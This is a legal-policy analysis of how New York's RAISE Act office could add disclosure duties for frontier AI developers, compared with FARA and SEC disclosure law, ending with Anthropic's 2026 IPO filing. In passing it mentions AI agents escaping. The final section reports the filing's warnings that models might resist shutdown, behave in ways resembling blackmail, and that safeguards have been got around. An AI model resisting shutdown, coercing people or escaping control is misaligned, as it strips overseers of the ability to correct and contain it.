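The State Administrative Procedure Act (SAPA) normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule in the State Register and take comments for at least 60 days. If the agency then revises the proposal substantially, it has to publish the new version and take comments again. Even if the office published a proposal on the day the RAISE Act takes effect, the comment period would last into March 2027.

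The agency must also prepare a regulatory impact statement in which it gives its best estimate of the costs, explains why the rule goes beyond any federal minimum standards, and considers ways to limit the harm to small businesses. The insurance case suggests that these requirements aren't very demanding for an agency that takes them seriously. DFS gave no dollar figure for its best-interest rule. It predicted minimal costs because firms could use their existing procedures, and it dismissed a trade group's estimate of $5 million to $10 million as inflated. Singas accepted this, noting that a best estimate can be a range rather than a precise sum. DFS had also gone through two rounds of comment and changed the proposal in response.

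An agency can skip prior notice if public health, safety or welfare requires a rule immediately. The emergency rule lasts up to 90 days unless the agency renews it. State regulators first issued the predecessor of the best-interest rule this way in 2010 and didn't make it final until 2013. For the example filing, 90 days would cover about one quarterly report. A gradual rise in automated research is also hard to describe as an emergency, though another escape by AI agents would be a better reason for an emergency rule on near misses. The emergency procedure would save time but wouldn't add to the office's powers.

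A procedural mistake can invalidate a regulation. *Court Annuls New York State's Wetlands Regulations* (Geneslaw, 2026) reports that a trial court in Albany annulled all of the state's new wetlands regulations in April 2026. The legislature had amended the wetlands statute in 2022 to support a new system, but the environmental agency hadn't reviewed the regulations' possible harms as thoroughly as a separate environmental law requires. A reporting rule for AI developers is unlikely to need much environmental review, but a serious failure to comply with SAPA could also invalidate it.

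### Adding a question to the portal

The office would save months if it could put the example filing's question on its registration portal without rulemaking. SAPA doesn't require rulemaking for forms and instructions that have no legal effect of their own and merely explain existing requirements. A field for the developer's address clearly qualifies, because section 1428 already requires the address. A question that developers can leave blank without consequence clearly qualifies too.

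Every large developer would have to answer a compulsory question about research automation, and one that refused might face the daily $1,000 penalty and a claim that it was operating without a valid statement. The office's best argument is that the question's legal effect comes from section 1428(2), which requires the statement to contain whatever information the office requires. The developer would reply that no developer has a duty to answer until the office writes the question.

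The developer would probably win this argument. New York courts generally treat a fixed, general principle as a rule if an agency applies it without regard to individual circumstances, and a compulsory question for every large developer fits that description. A court could then refuse to enforce the question without deciding whether section 1428(2) covers safety information.

In *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, Acting Superintendent Asrow (2026) told legislators that DFS had adopted regulations requiring commercial insurers to collect demographic data that policyholders volunteer, but had sent insurers a formal request for data on primary care spending. The request is some precedent for gathering information without a new rule, but DFS supervises insurers under statutes that don't cover AI developers.

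The same problem affects the guidance DFS has already issued on quarterly internal-use summaries. SAPA exempts interpretive statements, like forms, only if they have no legal effect of their own. If the state tried to penalize a developer for sending a summary 40 days after the quarter ended, the developer could argue that the 30-day deadline was only advice until the office adopted it as a rule.

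### The example filing in court

If the office instead adopted the example filing as a rule under section 1429, its lawyers would want the court to follow *Stevens* rather than *Boreali*. Section 1429 is limited to reporting and publication about frontier AI, whereas the Public Health Council's statute in *Boreali* extended to anything that affected health. A developer would answer that the forensic commission in *Stevens* had an explicit instruction to define a match, while the office may only "consider" requirements that the Act doesn't specify.

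Both sides could cite the memo that Hochul issued when she signed the first version of the Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, the memo described a new office that would "receive these reports and help facilitate transparency and safety". A developer would emphasize "receive these reports", while the office would emphasize the words after it, which are close to the wording of section 1429. The memo is weak evidence either way, since it summarizes an agreement that the legislature hadn't yet enacted.

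After a decision as close as *Stevens*, a cautious judge would probably decide whether "consider" includes the power to adopt, then go through the four considerations whatever the answer.

**Purpose.** The office would begin with the legislature's finding that "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" are necessary. The share of research done by models would help show how quickly they are taking over the work of building their successors. The developer's best reply, based on the soft cap, would be that the figure measures productivity and is relevant to catastrophic risk only if automation speeds up progress, faster progress weakens oversight, and weaker oversight makes a disaster more likely.

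A court would probably find the connection close enough. Private salaries were outside the health department's responsibility for state money, whereas the RAISE Act already covers risks from using models inside the company. The office could strengthen its case by asking how people supervise the automated work as well as how much there is. Asking for research budgets or staff numbers would weaken its case.

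**Value judgments.** A reporting duty leaves developers free to automate as much research as they like, so the office wouldn't have to choose an acceptable amount. In a footnote to *Stevens*, Wilson wrote that the city agency in the soda case could have required calorie labels even though it couldn't limit cup sizes. The footnote wasn't necessary to the decision, but it probably helps the office more than any other passage in these cases.

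A developer would look for exemptions. If the office excused companies that found the filing expensive, the rule would start to resemble the smoking code. The office could avoid this by keeping to the Act's definition of a large frontier developer. A waiver for companies that cannot reliably measure the share would be safer, because it would protect the accuracy of the filings, as the hard cap's waivers protected the quality of care.

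The office would present the filing as a detail of the existing system for internal-use risk. The developer would respond that the office was writing on a clean slate, because nothing in that system requires a metric. Someone would have to define AI research, choose a unit of measurement and decide how to divide credit when a person and a model work together. If the office settled these questions in a long technical manual, it would look much more like an agency making its own policy. A short rule that let each developer explain its method would be safer in court, but the figures would be harder to compare.

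The duties that the March 2026 amendment dropped concerned testing procedures and safety protocols, so they have little bearing on research automation. To argue from failed bills, a developer would need to find a series of them that would have required this kind of filing, and even then Wilson's opinion would make the argument difficult.

**Expertise.** The office's claim to expertise is weak for now, since DIGIT has barely begun to hire. The office could claim the experience of the rest of DFS, because the Act places it within the department. Asrow testified to having developed three pieces of AI guidance there in 2024, on insurance underwriting and pricing, customer service at virtual-currency companies, and cybersecurity. But a developer could fairly say that supervising how insurers use AI teaches an agency little about how AI companies do research. The office would have a stronger claim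 if it spent a year reading quarterly summaries, consulted the center at Binghamton, and put what it learned into the rulemaking record.

In making the rule, the office should find it easy to address the impact on small businesses, since the duty would apply only to groups with more than $500 million in revenue. Costs would need more care, because some AI developers may not record what share of research their models perform. DFS could predict minimal costs for the insurance rule because firms could use their existing systems, but the office would have to ask developers and report a plausible range. It would also need to record the determination about safety and transparency that section 1429 requires, and give its reasons.

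**Rationality.** A court upholds a rule that has a rational basis and isn't arbitrary, and judges are not supposed to second-guess the policy behind it. The developer's best argument is that companies would count differently, so the numbers would mislead the office. The office would answer that a rough figure can still show a trend within one company, which is probably enough. In *LeadingAge*, the hard cap had a rational basis because a task force had found excessive pay and state health spending was growing rapidly, so the office should have some evidence about automated research before it proposes the rule.

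The developer could also argue that "AI research" is too vague. A rule must give an ordinary person fair notice of what it requires and give officials clear standards for enforcing it. An intermediate court accepted a similar argument against the best-interest insurance rule, but the Court of Appeals reversed. Someone who challenges a rule before the agency enforces it must show that it is vague in all its applications, which is very hard. Terms like "materiality" and "complexity" survived in the insurance rule, so a reasonable definition of research would probably survive too, even if it left some borderline cases.

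The example filing would probably survive a challenge under state law if a court accepted that "consider" includes the power to adopt. Most of the risk is that a court would read the word more narrowly. Developers could still raise federal constitutional objections.

### A duty to file raw evaluation results

Suppose the office wanted the raw results of safety tests, including the prompts, the model's answers and the scores. This would be easier to defend than the example filing in two respects, because developers already have the material and it is more directly relevant to catastrophic risk than a figure about research productivity.

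A developer's best argument is that the legislature chose to require summaries in both the transparency report and the quarterly filing. It could cite that choice and the 2026 foster care ruling to argue that the office was undoing a careful compromise, especially if the raw data lacked the protection that summaries have. It would add that the legislature had already dropped a duty to describe testing procedures in detail.

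The office would reply that section 1429 provides for "additional" requirements, so it must allow something beyond what the Act already requires. The duty that the legislature dropped differs from a confidential filing of results, because it concerned how developers test their models and much of it would have applied to published documents.

Raw results can also contain dangerous information, for example about biological weapons. The office would therefore have to weigh oversight against security, which might look like the kind of value judgment that led the court to strike down the smoking code. But the New York State Senate's text gives the office some guidance. When the office passes reports to other agencies, it may consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, and developers may redact published documents for similar reasons. A rule that used the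 same criteria would apply the legislature's own list of concerns.

Scale would be a bigger problem. A rule requiring every result from every test could produce far more data than a new office could read, and a developer could argue that this made the rule irrational. A court might well uphold a rule that required results only from tests a developer had summarized in its transparency report, and only when the office had a specific question about the summary. Demanding every result each quarter would be much riskier and would also face stronger trade-secret objections.

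### A duty to commission an outside audit

An audit requirement would probably fail under section 1429, which covers "reporting or publication requirements for information", because it would make developers hire an auditor and open their records to that auditor. The office could argue that an audit produces a report, and that the Act already requires developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators. But the Act lets developers decide how much to use them.

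The taxi case wouldn't support the rule. The taxi commission could make owners buy a particular vehicle because it had broad authority over the whole industry, whereas the office has authority over information. The office would also have to decide who counts as independent, who pays the auditor, what the auditor may see and what standard applies. Illinois settled several of these questions in its statute. If the New York office settled them itself, it would be writing on close to a clean slate.

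The Act's history weakens the office's position, although part of that history is uncertain. Davis Wright Tremaine's alert lists an annual independent audit among the duties in the law that Hochul signed in December 2025. Large developers would have had to publish a redacted summary report and send it to the state's homeland security division. But the alert mixes versions of the law, since it also describes the new DFS office and the reduced penalties, which came from the agreed changes. It is therefore not conclusive evidence that the signed text contained the audit. CSIS reports that New York dropped an audit requirement after fierce opposition, but its account doesn't establish when.

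In court, it would matter when the legislature dropped the audit. If the signed text contained it, the March 2026 amendment removed it in the same bill that gave the office its power to consider additional requirements. A developer could then argue that the legislature rejected audits when it defined the office's role. If legislators dropped the audit before first passing the Act, the developer could point only to one abandoned proposal, which counts for less under *LeadingAge*.

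The office has a clever answer even to the stronger version of the argument. The amendment also removed the duty to send safety protocols to the state, yet section 1429 lists the transmission of frameworks as something the office could consider. The legislature can therefore remove a duty from the Act and still leave it to the office. But the drafters mentioned transmission and not audits. That omission, together with the limit to reporting and publication, probably decides the issue against the office.

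The office could pursue some of the same goals in other ways. It could require developers to report whether an outside auditor had examined their compliance and to submit any existing audit report. It could also review frameworks with the Binghamton center and pass the cost on to large developers under section 1428. Neither approach would give an outsider the access to internal records that an auditor needs.

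## Foreign-agent registration: what the Attorney General may add to the form

Since 1942, the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) has combined a long list of required disclosures with a catch-all clause that lets the US Attorney General ask registered foreign agents for further information. Section 1428(2) of the RAISE Act similarly lets New York's office add to the disclosure statement. FARA's clause is more precise than New York's, and federal officials have had eight decades to use it.

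Congress passed FARA in 1938 to expose foreign propaganda, and later amendments shifted its focus toward lobbying and advocacy, as Straus explains in *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)* (2020). The act applies to agents of "foreign principals", which can be governments, political parties, companies or individuals. The statute, reproduced in the Department of Justice's *FARA Index and Act*, defines an agent as someone who acts at a foreign principal's order or request, or under its direction or control. In the United States, the person must also engage in political activities, work as a publicist or political consultant, raise or distribute money, or represent the principal before the US government. Diplomats, ordinary traders, lawyers in court and some registered lobbyists are exempt.

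The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) allows agents to work for foreign clients but requires them to disclose the relationship and label the material they distribute, so that the government and the public can judge what they say with that relationship in mind. The Justice Department counted about 517 active registrants when it proposed new FARA regulations in the Federal Register (2025).

### The eleven items

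Section 612(a) of title 22 of the U.S. Code lists what a registration statement must include. The first nine items are specific:

- the registrant's name, addresses, nationality or legal structure, and owners (items 1 and 2);
- its business, its employees and its foreign principals, including who controls or finances those principals (item 3);
- its agreements with the principals and what it does for them (item 4);
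- what it has received from them in the past 60 days (item 5);
- similar work it does for itself or for clients who aren't foreign principals, with details of those clients (items 6 and 7);
- what it has spent on the work in the past 60 days, and its political contributions (item 8);
- any other agreements under which it does work that requires registration (item 9).

Item 10, the catch-all clause, lets the Attorney General "from time to time require" other statements, information or documents "pertinent to the purposes of this subchapter", with due regard for national security and the public interest.

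Item 11 requires an agent to add any facts needed to keep its other answers from misleading. Suppose an agent truthfully reports spending nothing on advertising because its client paid the advertisers directly. Item 8 covers only the agent's own spending, but if that answer would otherwise mislead, item 11 would require the agent to disclose that the client paid.

The opening words of section 612(a) make all eleven items "material". FARA makes it a crime to willfully omit a material fact that the registration statement must contain, so willfully omitting a fact the Attorney General validly required under item 10 would carry the same criminal penalty as willfully omitting the client's name.

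Item 10 comes after the specific items, so a court is more likely to read it in light of them than to read New York's section 1428(2) in a similar way. A registrant could argue that the Attorney General may ask only for more facts about who the agent is, whom it works for, who pays and what it does. But items 1 to 9 are so broad that this limit would exclude very little that was pertinent to FARA's purposes.

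Both clauses have had their current wording since 1942. Congress rewrote the whole section that year, and the U.S. Code's notes on the amendments of 1950, 1966 and 2007 record no change to either item. The notes don't show whether the 1938 list had an earlier version of them. President Roosevelt vetoed the first attempt at the 1942 rewrite because Congress had drafted it "in peacetime to protect a nation at peace", according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Rep. No. 77-2038* (1942). The version that became law moved FARA from the Secretary of State to the Attorney General, according to the law firm Caplin & Drysdale. Item 10's reference to national security fits that wartime setting.

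### One registrant's filings

Suppose a foreign trade ministry hires a public relations firm in Washington to build support for a tariff cut. The firm has ten days to register, and the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that it may not start work until it has registered. The firm files the main registration form, NSD-1, online and pays $305. It also files Exhibit A about the ministry, Exhibit B about the contract and the planned work, and Exhibit C with its own articles and bylaws. Each non-clerical staff member who works directly on the account files a short form.

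The detailed rules under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) are in part 5 of title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They authorize the Assistant Attorney General for National Security to prescribe new forms, and they require registrants to answer every question. They also define "rules and regulations" to include the forms and their instructions. FARA makes it a crime to willfully violate a regulation, so a firm that deliberately refused to answer a new question would arguably risk prosecution.

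Changing the form requires some public procedure. For an earlier renewal of Form NSD-1, the department gave notice in the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2017) and sought approval from the White House budget office under the Paperwork Reduction Act. This process is less demanding than the rulemaking that New York's office would probably need to add a compulsory question, although a registrant could argue that a question imposing a new federal duty also requires rulemaking.

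Every six months, the firm must file a supplement covering the period just ended, with whatever facts the Attorney General considers necessary to make the required information "accurate, complete, and current". This second discretionary power is for keeping the listed information up to date, not adding to the list. Between supplements, the firm has ten days to report changes to certain items and 48 hours to file copies of the material it distributes.

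The Attorney General may also require more frequent supplements "in any particular case" where FARA's purposes require it. The department could therefore make the PR firm file quarterly without issuing a new regulation. Requiring all 517 registrants to do so would be hard to reconcile with the phrase "in any particular case".

### Which questions depend on item 10

The Department of Justice's *Registration Statement* (Form NSD-1, revised October 2023) doesn't settle this. It cites section 612(a) as a whole, using its original number, section 2(a), and doesn't mention item 10. Matching the form's questions to the statute gives only a probable answer.

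| Questions on Form NSD-1 | Likeliest basis |
|---|---|
| Name, addresses, nationality, officers and ownership | Items 1 and 2 |
| Foreign principals and the staff who work for them | Item 3 |
| Money and things of value received | Item 5 |
| Spending and political contributions | Item 8 |
| Media, audiences, languages and budget for informational materials | Probably item 4, which covers methods and proposed activities; otherwise item 10 |
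| An individual's year of birth; an organization's number of members | No exact match in items 1 to 9; item 10 or the general power over forms |

The questions in the last row are the most likely to depend on item 10, and they are minor. Even they may not depend on it, because section 620 separately lets the Attorney General issue whatever "rules, regulations, and forms" are necessary to carry out FARA. A newer form may now be in use, since federal approval for the 2023 version ran only to 31 October 2026. PolicyRisk's *Justice Department Updates Key Foreign Agent Registration Form* (2026) reports that the department proposed an update in April and predicts that it will not add a large burden.

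In at least one place, the department requires less than the statute. The statute's item 3 requires "a complete list of registrant's employees", but a regulation narrows this to employees who work directly for the foreign principal's interests. The Attorney General has an express power to excuse registrants from particular items by regulation, whereas New York's two clauses concern only additions.

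The 2025 proposal is better evidence of how the department adds a requirement. It sought public comment on a new regulation that would require registrants to provide a business email address and telephone number, separately from the registration statement, so that the department could follow up on overdue and deficient filings. The department cited section 620 and two narrower powers as its authority, but not item 10. Its use of rulemaking to collect contact details suggests that it doesn't regard item 10 as a quick way to create new duties.

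### Incomplete filings and refusals

If the department finds the PR firm's statement deficient, it must tell the firm in writing what is wrong. Ten days after receiving the notice, the firm may no longer act as an agent unless it has filed an amended statement that fully complies. Under the regulations, a firm that amends in time can keep working unless it then receives a notice of noncompliance. Section 1428 of the RAISE Act also makes it unlawful to operate without a current statement, but it has no comparable procedure for rejecting one.

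Under the U.S. Code's *Books and records* section, officials who enforce FARA can also inspect the firm's records, which it must keep for three years after its registration ends. The regulations extend these rules to correspondence with the client, contracts, bank statements and minute books. An official who can read the correspondence has less need to add a question about it to the form, which may partly explain why there is so little evidence of item 10 being used.

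If a firm still refuses to comply, the Attorney General can ask a federal court for an injunction. Congress added that remedy in 1966 for cases of inadequate compliance (U.S. House of Representatives, *H. Rep. No. 89-1470*, 1966). Willful violations can bring up to five years in prison.

Such cases were rare for decades. Hickey, in *Deputy Assistant Attorney General National Security Division Adam Hickey Delivers Remarks*, counted only seven criminal prosecutions between 1966 and 2016, and said a civil injunction in 2019 was the first in nearly 30 years. At least one demand to register has gone unenforced. In 2020 the department told AJ+, a US affiliate of Al Jazeera, to register within 30 days. More than five years later, AJ+ had neither registered nor been sued, according to Mondaq's *FARA Enforcement Update* (2025), which calls this apparently the only such case.

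No court appears to have decided how far item 10 extends. The closest case may be *Attorney General v. Covington & Burling* from the 1970s, the subject of two law-review pieces in the FARA.us bibliography. The case concerned attorney-client privilege, not whether a new question was pertinent to FARA's purposes.

Courts have dealt more with who must register, and they have read the law broadly. In *Attorney General v. Irish Northern Aid Committee* (1982), a federal appeals court held that a group could be a foreign agent without meeting the ordinary legal test of agency. The court looked instead at whether the relationship called for registration to serve FARA's "informative purposes". A federal court in Florida took the same approach in *RM Broadcasting v. Department of Justice* (2019). A judge who followed these decisions would probably also read "pertinent to the purposes" broadly, although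 the decisions interpreted a different part of the statute.

### Discretion and selective use

FARA's critics worry mostly about the discretion to decide who must register and whom to pursue. Covington's *FARA A Guide for the Perplexed* (2026) calls it a "famously vague criminal statute". Because a mere request from a foreign principal can be enough to make a group its agent, a nonprofit that does policy work with a foreign partner may struggle to tell whether it has become one.

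According to Wiley Rein's *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024), Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Justice Department in November 2024 alleging that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, had tried to shape US policy without registering as a foreign agent. His examples included co-hosting a San Francisco conference on the future of AI safety evaluations, answering federal agencies' requests for comment, testifying at a Senate forum and lobbying policymakers. Cruz argued that the Centre's US branch was a shell under foreign control, and asked for the department's records on whether the group should register.

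Much of this is ordinary work for a policy institute. FARA exempts academic and scientific activities, but under the regulations an agent who also engages in political activities loses that exemption. The Centre's status would therefore depend on whether its US branch acted for a foreign principal. A senator's letter shows how easily a political opponent can raise that question, but it doesn't establish that the branch did so.

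Enforcement policy has since changed more than once. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage by foreign government actors", according to Jenner & Block's *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security Enforcement*. She told staff to focus on civil enforcement, regulation and guidance. Prosecutors later cited the policy when they dropped a FARA-related charge against Congressman Henry Cuellar.

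That September, however, President Trump directed federal task forces to pursue FARA charges against nongovernmental organizations and others suspected of supporting domestic terrorism (Mondaq, *FARA Enforcement In 2025*, 2026). By December, lawyers at a FARA conference thought universities with grants from foreign state-owned companies might also attract attention (Arnold & Porter, *The FARA Bar Meets for ACI's 7th National Forum on FARA*, 2025).

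In September 2026, the Justice Department publicly warned that people who demonstrate on behalf of a foreign power may have to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). Izant and Turgeon (2026) discussed the warning's implications for protesters in *DOJ's Unusual Warning Puts Protests In FARA Crosshairs*. Congress had not amended the statute during any of these changes.

The department replies that it targets undisclosed foreign control, not opinions. In the same warning, it promised not to inhibit protected speech or let anyone's political associations influence its decisions, as quoted in The Ritz Herald's *Justice Department Warns of Prison Risk for Unregistered Foreign Agents*. FARA's safeguards are more reassuring than that promise. A criminal conviction requires a willful violation, and anyone planning a real activity can request a confidential opinion on whether to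 register, which costs $96 and normally arrives within 30 days. These protections help a group that wants to comply, but they don't stop officials from investigating their critics first.

The 2025 rule proposal would exempt people who only promote tourism or business travel, about 56 of the current registrants. It would also rewrite the exemption for activities that don't predominantly serve a foreign interest, listing four situations in which an agent cannot use it and several factors to weigh in other cases. Labels on agents' material would have to name the foreign principal's country, even though both commenters on that question thought the burden outweighed the benefit.

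By December 2026 the rule still wasn't final. In August the department said it was considering a version with "many, but not all" of the proposals and wider exemptions for corporations and law firms, but Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) notes that the department set no date. On 23 November, Bowman and Ginsburg's *Companies Can Prepare For Likely Changes To FARA Regime* (2026) still called the changes "likely". The future of criminal enforcement is also unclear. Mondaq's *FARA's Future* cites signs that the department may be expanding it despite the February 2025 limits.

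### What New York's clauses lack

Item 10 lets the Attorney General "require" information, which avoids the question of whether a power to "consider" a requirement includes a power to impose it. It expressly limits this power to information pertinent to FARA's purposes, which a separate passage of the Act explains. Section 1428(2) has no such limit, and section 1429 attaches its limit to the weaker power to "consider" requirements.

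The Attorney General must also have regard to national security and the public interest. This duty is vague and probably wouldn't defeat many demands, but a court could check whether the agency's reasons addressed it. Neither New York clause requires the office to weigh any competing interest before asking for more. If section 1429 had item 10's wording, the office could defend the example filing mainly by showing that automated research was relevant to catastrophic risk.

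The biggest practical difference is that FARA registration statements are public records. The Justice Department must put their contents in an online database searchable by each category of information in section 612(a). Item 10 is one of those categories, so an answer to a new question in the registration statement would presumably go online too. In its 2025 proposal, the department was concerned that publishing registrants' home addresses could endanger them and discourage registration, but it concluded that the statute doesn't let it redact the addresses before posting.

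Public disclosure makes sense for a law meant to tell the public who is paying for political influence. But publishing the example filing would let each developer's rivals learn every quarter how far it had automated its research. A legislature that adapted item 10 for AI developers would therefore have to write its own confidentiality rule.

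## Securities filings: how a general power built a detailed disclosure system

US securities law also lists required disclosures and lets the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), require more. The SEC has used this power far more than the Justice Department has used item 10, and much of what a listed company now publishes about itself comes from SEC rules on subjects that Congress never specified. Those rules are based on the Securities Act of 1933, which covers companies that offer securities to the public, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which covers companies whose securities already trade.

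### A list, then a power to add to it

A company must file a registration statement before it can sell shares to the public. Section 7 of the Securities Act requires the statement to contain the information in Schedule A, a list of 32 items that includes the company's business, directors, large shareholders, debts, accounts and plans for the money raised. The statement must also contain any other information the SEC requires by rule as "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors".

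Like the foreign-agent clause, that sentence lets the agency "require" information, so it avoids the doubt over "consider" in New York's section 1429. It also requires the SEC to act "by rules or regulations", so the SEC cannot simply add a compulsory question to a web form.

The Exchange Act spreads similar powers over several sections.

| Section | What the SEC may do | Standard |
|---|---|---|
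| 12 | Decide what a company must tell it, on listed subjects, when registering a class of securities | The same words as section 7 |
| 13 | Require updates, annual reports and quarterly reports | "Proper protection of investors" and fair dealing in the security |
| 23 | Make rules to implement the Act | "Necessary or appropriate" for that purpose, after considering the effect on competition |

Section 23 resembles the first sentence of New York's section 1429. Sections 12 and 13 are narrower than section 7. Section 12 lets the SEC require information on particular subjects, starting with the "organization, financial structure, and nature of the business", and section 13 doesn't mention the public interest. A company that objected to a quarterly report on research automation could argue that Congress authorized only periodic reports that help investors. The SEC would reply that how an AI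 company does research is part of the nature of its business, and that investors care about it.

Section 7 may not be much broader in practice, even though "or" seems to make the public interest a separate ground. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the Supreme Court held that "public interest" in a regulatory statute takes its meaning from the statute's purposes and doesn't give the agency a general license to promote public welfare. A requirement to disclose safety information with no connection to investors would therefore be hard to defend, and opponents of the SEC's 2024 climate rule made a similar objection.

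Courts also check the SEC's reasons for a rule, so its broad power does not guarantee that the rule will survive. In 2023 a federal appeals court in New Orleans vacated a rule that would have required companies to disclose more about buying back their own shares, because the SEC had not responded properly to comments or adequately supported its analysis of costs and benefits.

### From two items to a whole code

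The SEC keeps most of its non-financial disclosure requirements in Regulation S-K. It adopted the regulation in 1977 with only two items, which required companies to describe their business and their properties. In 1982 the SEC expanded the regulation into a common set of items for both Acts. Each form lists the items a company must answer. Form S-1 is the usual registration statement for a first public offering, Form 10-K is the annual report, and Form 10-Q is the quarterly report. Companies use Form 8-K to disclose important events between these periodic reports.

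This structure makes additions fairly easy. The SEC writes a new item, the forms refer to it, and thousands of companies have to comply. In 2020, for example, the SEC replaced a requirement that companies state their number of employees with a broader one to describe their "human capital", including any measures that management focuses on in running the business, if they are material. Congress had not passed a statute on the subject.

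### The cybersecurity rule

The SEC addressed cybersecurity through guidance before it adopted specific disclosure requirements. In 2011 SEC staff explained which existing requirements might oblige a company to discuss cyber risks, and the Commission issued its own guidance in 2018. Neither document created a new duty. The Commission adopted binding cybersecurity rules in July 2023, citing section 7 of the Securities Act and sections 12, 13 and 23 of the Exchange Act among its sources of authority. Neither Schedule A nor the list in section 12 mentions cybersecurity. Two of the five commissioners voted against the rules. One of them, Hester Peirce, thought the majority recognized almost no limit on the SEC's disclosure power.

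Under Item 106 of Regulation S-K, a company must describe each year how it manages material cyber risks and who oversees that work. Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a company that discovers a cyber incident must decide "without unreasonable delay" whether it is material. If it is, the company must normally report it within four business days of that decision. The report must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company, but it can leave out technical details that would impede the response.

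The deadline runs from the company's decision, not the discovery, so a slow assessment delays the report. New York's 72-hour deadline for critical safety incidents allows much less delay, although it covers a narrower set of events.

The company can also wait if the US Attorney General finds that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and notifies the SEC in writing. The delay lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more, then by a final 60 in extraordinary circumstances involving national security. AT&T used this procedure in 2024 after hackers copied records of its customers' calls and texts. The company learned of the theft in April, the Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and AT&T disclosed the theft in July.

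Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, think the rule has worked. They write that companies now disclose incidents faster and in a more comparable form, and that the earlier guidance had prepared them, but their brief doesn't measure the improvement. In May 2025, five trade groups representing banks and other financial firms petitioned the SEC to rescind the incident report, arguing in part that criminals could use a victim's duty to publish as leverage for extortion. The rule was still in force that October, when Strauss and colleagues recommended it as a model for AI.

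### What counts as material

A company has to report a cyber incident only if it is material, and materiality also limits many items in Regulation S-K. Under *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about secret merger talks, the Supreme Court added that the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. A 2% chance of losing half the company could therefore well be material, even though a near-certain small fine usually isn't.

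The test also applies to the SEC's two completeness clauses. Rule 408 covers registration statements, and Rule 12b-20 covers Exchange Act filings such as annual and quarterly reports. Both require a company, in almost identical words, to add "such further material information, if any, as may be necessary" to keep its required statements from being misleading. They serve the same purpose as item 11 of the foreign-agent statute, but a company has to add a fact only if a reasonable investor would care about it.

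### When silence is lawful

A company may face less liability for omitting a subject entirely than for disclosing only part of it. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored fuel oil, much of it high in sulfur. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a limit on sulfur in ships' fuel, due to take effect in 2020, but Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its filings. When the company announced in 2018 that customers were giving up storage space, its share price fell about 41%. Moab Partners, an investor, sued for fraud. It argued that Item 303 of Regulation S-K, which requires companies to discuss known trends likely to affect their results, had obliged Macquarie to disclose the risk.

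In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court held that private investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b), the main antifraud rule, over a pure omission. The rule prohibits false statements and half-truths, so an investor must identify a company statement that the omission made misleading. Justice Sotomayor illustrated the difference between a pure omission and a half-truth by comparing a child who doesn't mention eating a whole cake with one who says only that he had dessert.

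Even after the decision, the SEC can still take action against a company that leaves out something Item 303 requires. Section 11 of the Securities Act also lets investors sue over a registration statement that omits a material fact the rules required, even if the company said nothing misleading. A developer therefore has more reason to be thorough when it first sells shares than in the quarterly reports that follow.

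### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took this route in 2026. It confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC on 1 June and filed the public version on 26 October. Its shares began trading on 19 November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The SEC's staff can ask a company to substantiate a claim or expand a discussion of risk, and they had several months to question Anthropic. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* counts five confidential amendments before the public filing. The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) contains the standard wording that postpones the effective date until the SEC agrees, and a company can't complete its sales before then. This gives the staff considerable leverage over an individual filer without any new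 rule. It isn't yet clear which of Anthropic's changes the staff prompted, because the SEC publishes its comment letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration becomes effective.

About 90 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's SEC filing concern risk, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic told investors that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It wrote that its most capable models had shown abilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons. It also wrote that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already got around them. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic also warned that models might "resist shutdown" or behave in ways "resembling blackmail", as Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reported.

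Most risk factors describe what could happen, and lawyers write them partly to protect the company from later lawsuits. The passages on Anthropic's own research are more specific. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports these figures:

- Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026.
- In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.
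- The value of Anthropic's own use of Claude, at customer prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Since April it had exceeded the monthly cost of employing people, leaving out stock awards.

The most important safety disclosure appeared in the amendments. Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress in one year that it would expect to take two years without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

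*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) traces how Anthropic's wording changed. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. It also dropped a line saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

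Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors and other readers of the amendment therefore learned of the determination from a securities filing. The safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, covered only that model and concluded, with some uncertainty, that it had not met the threshold.

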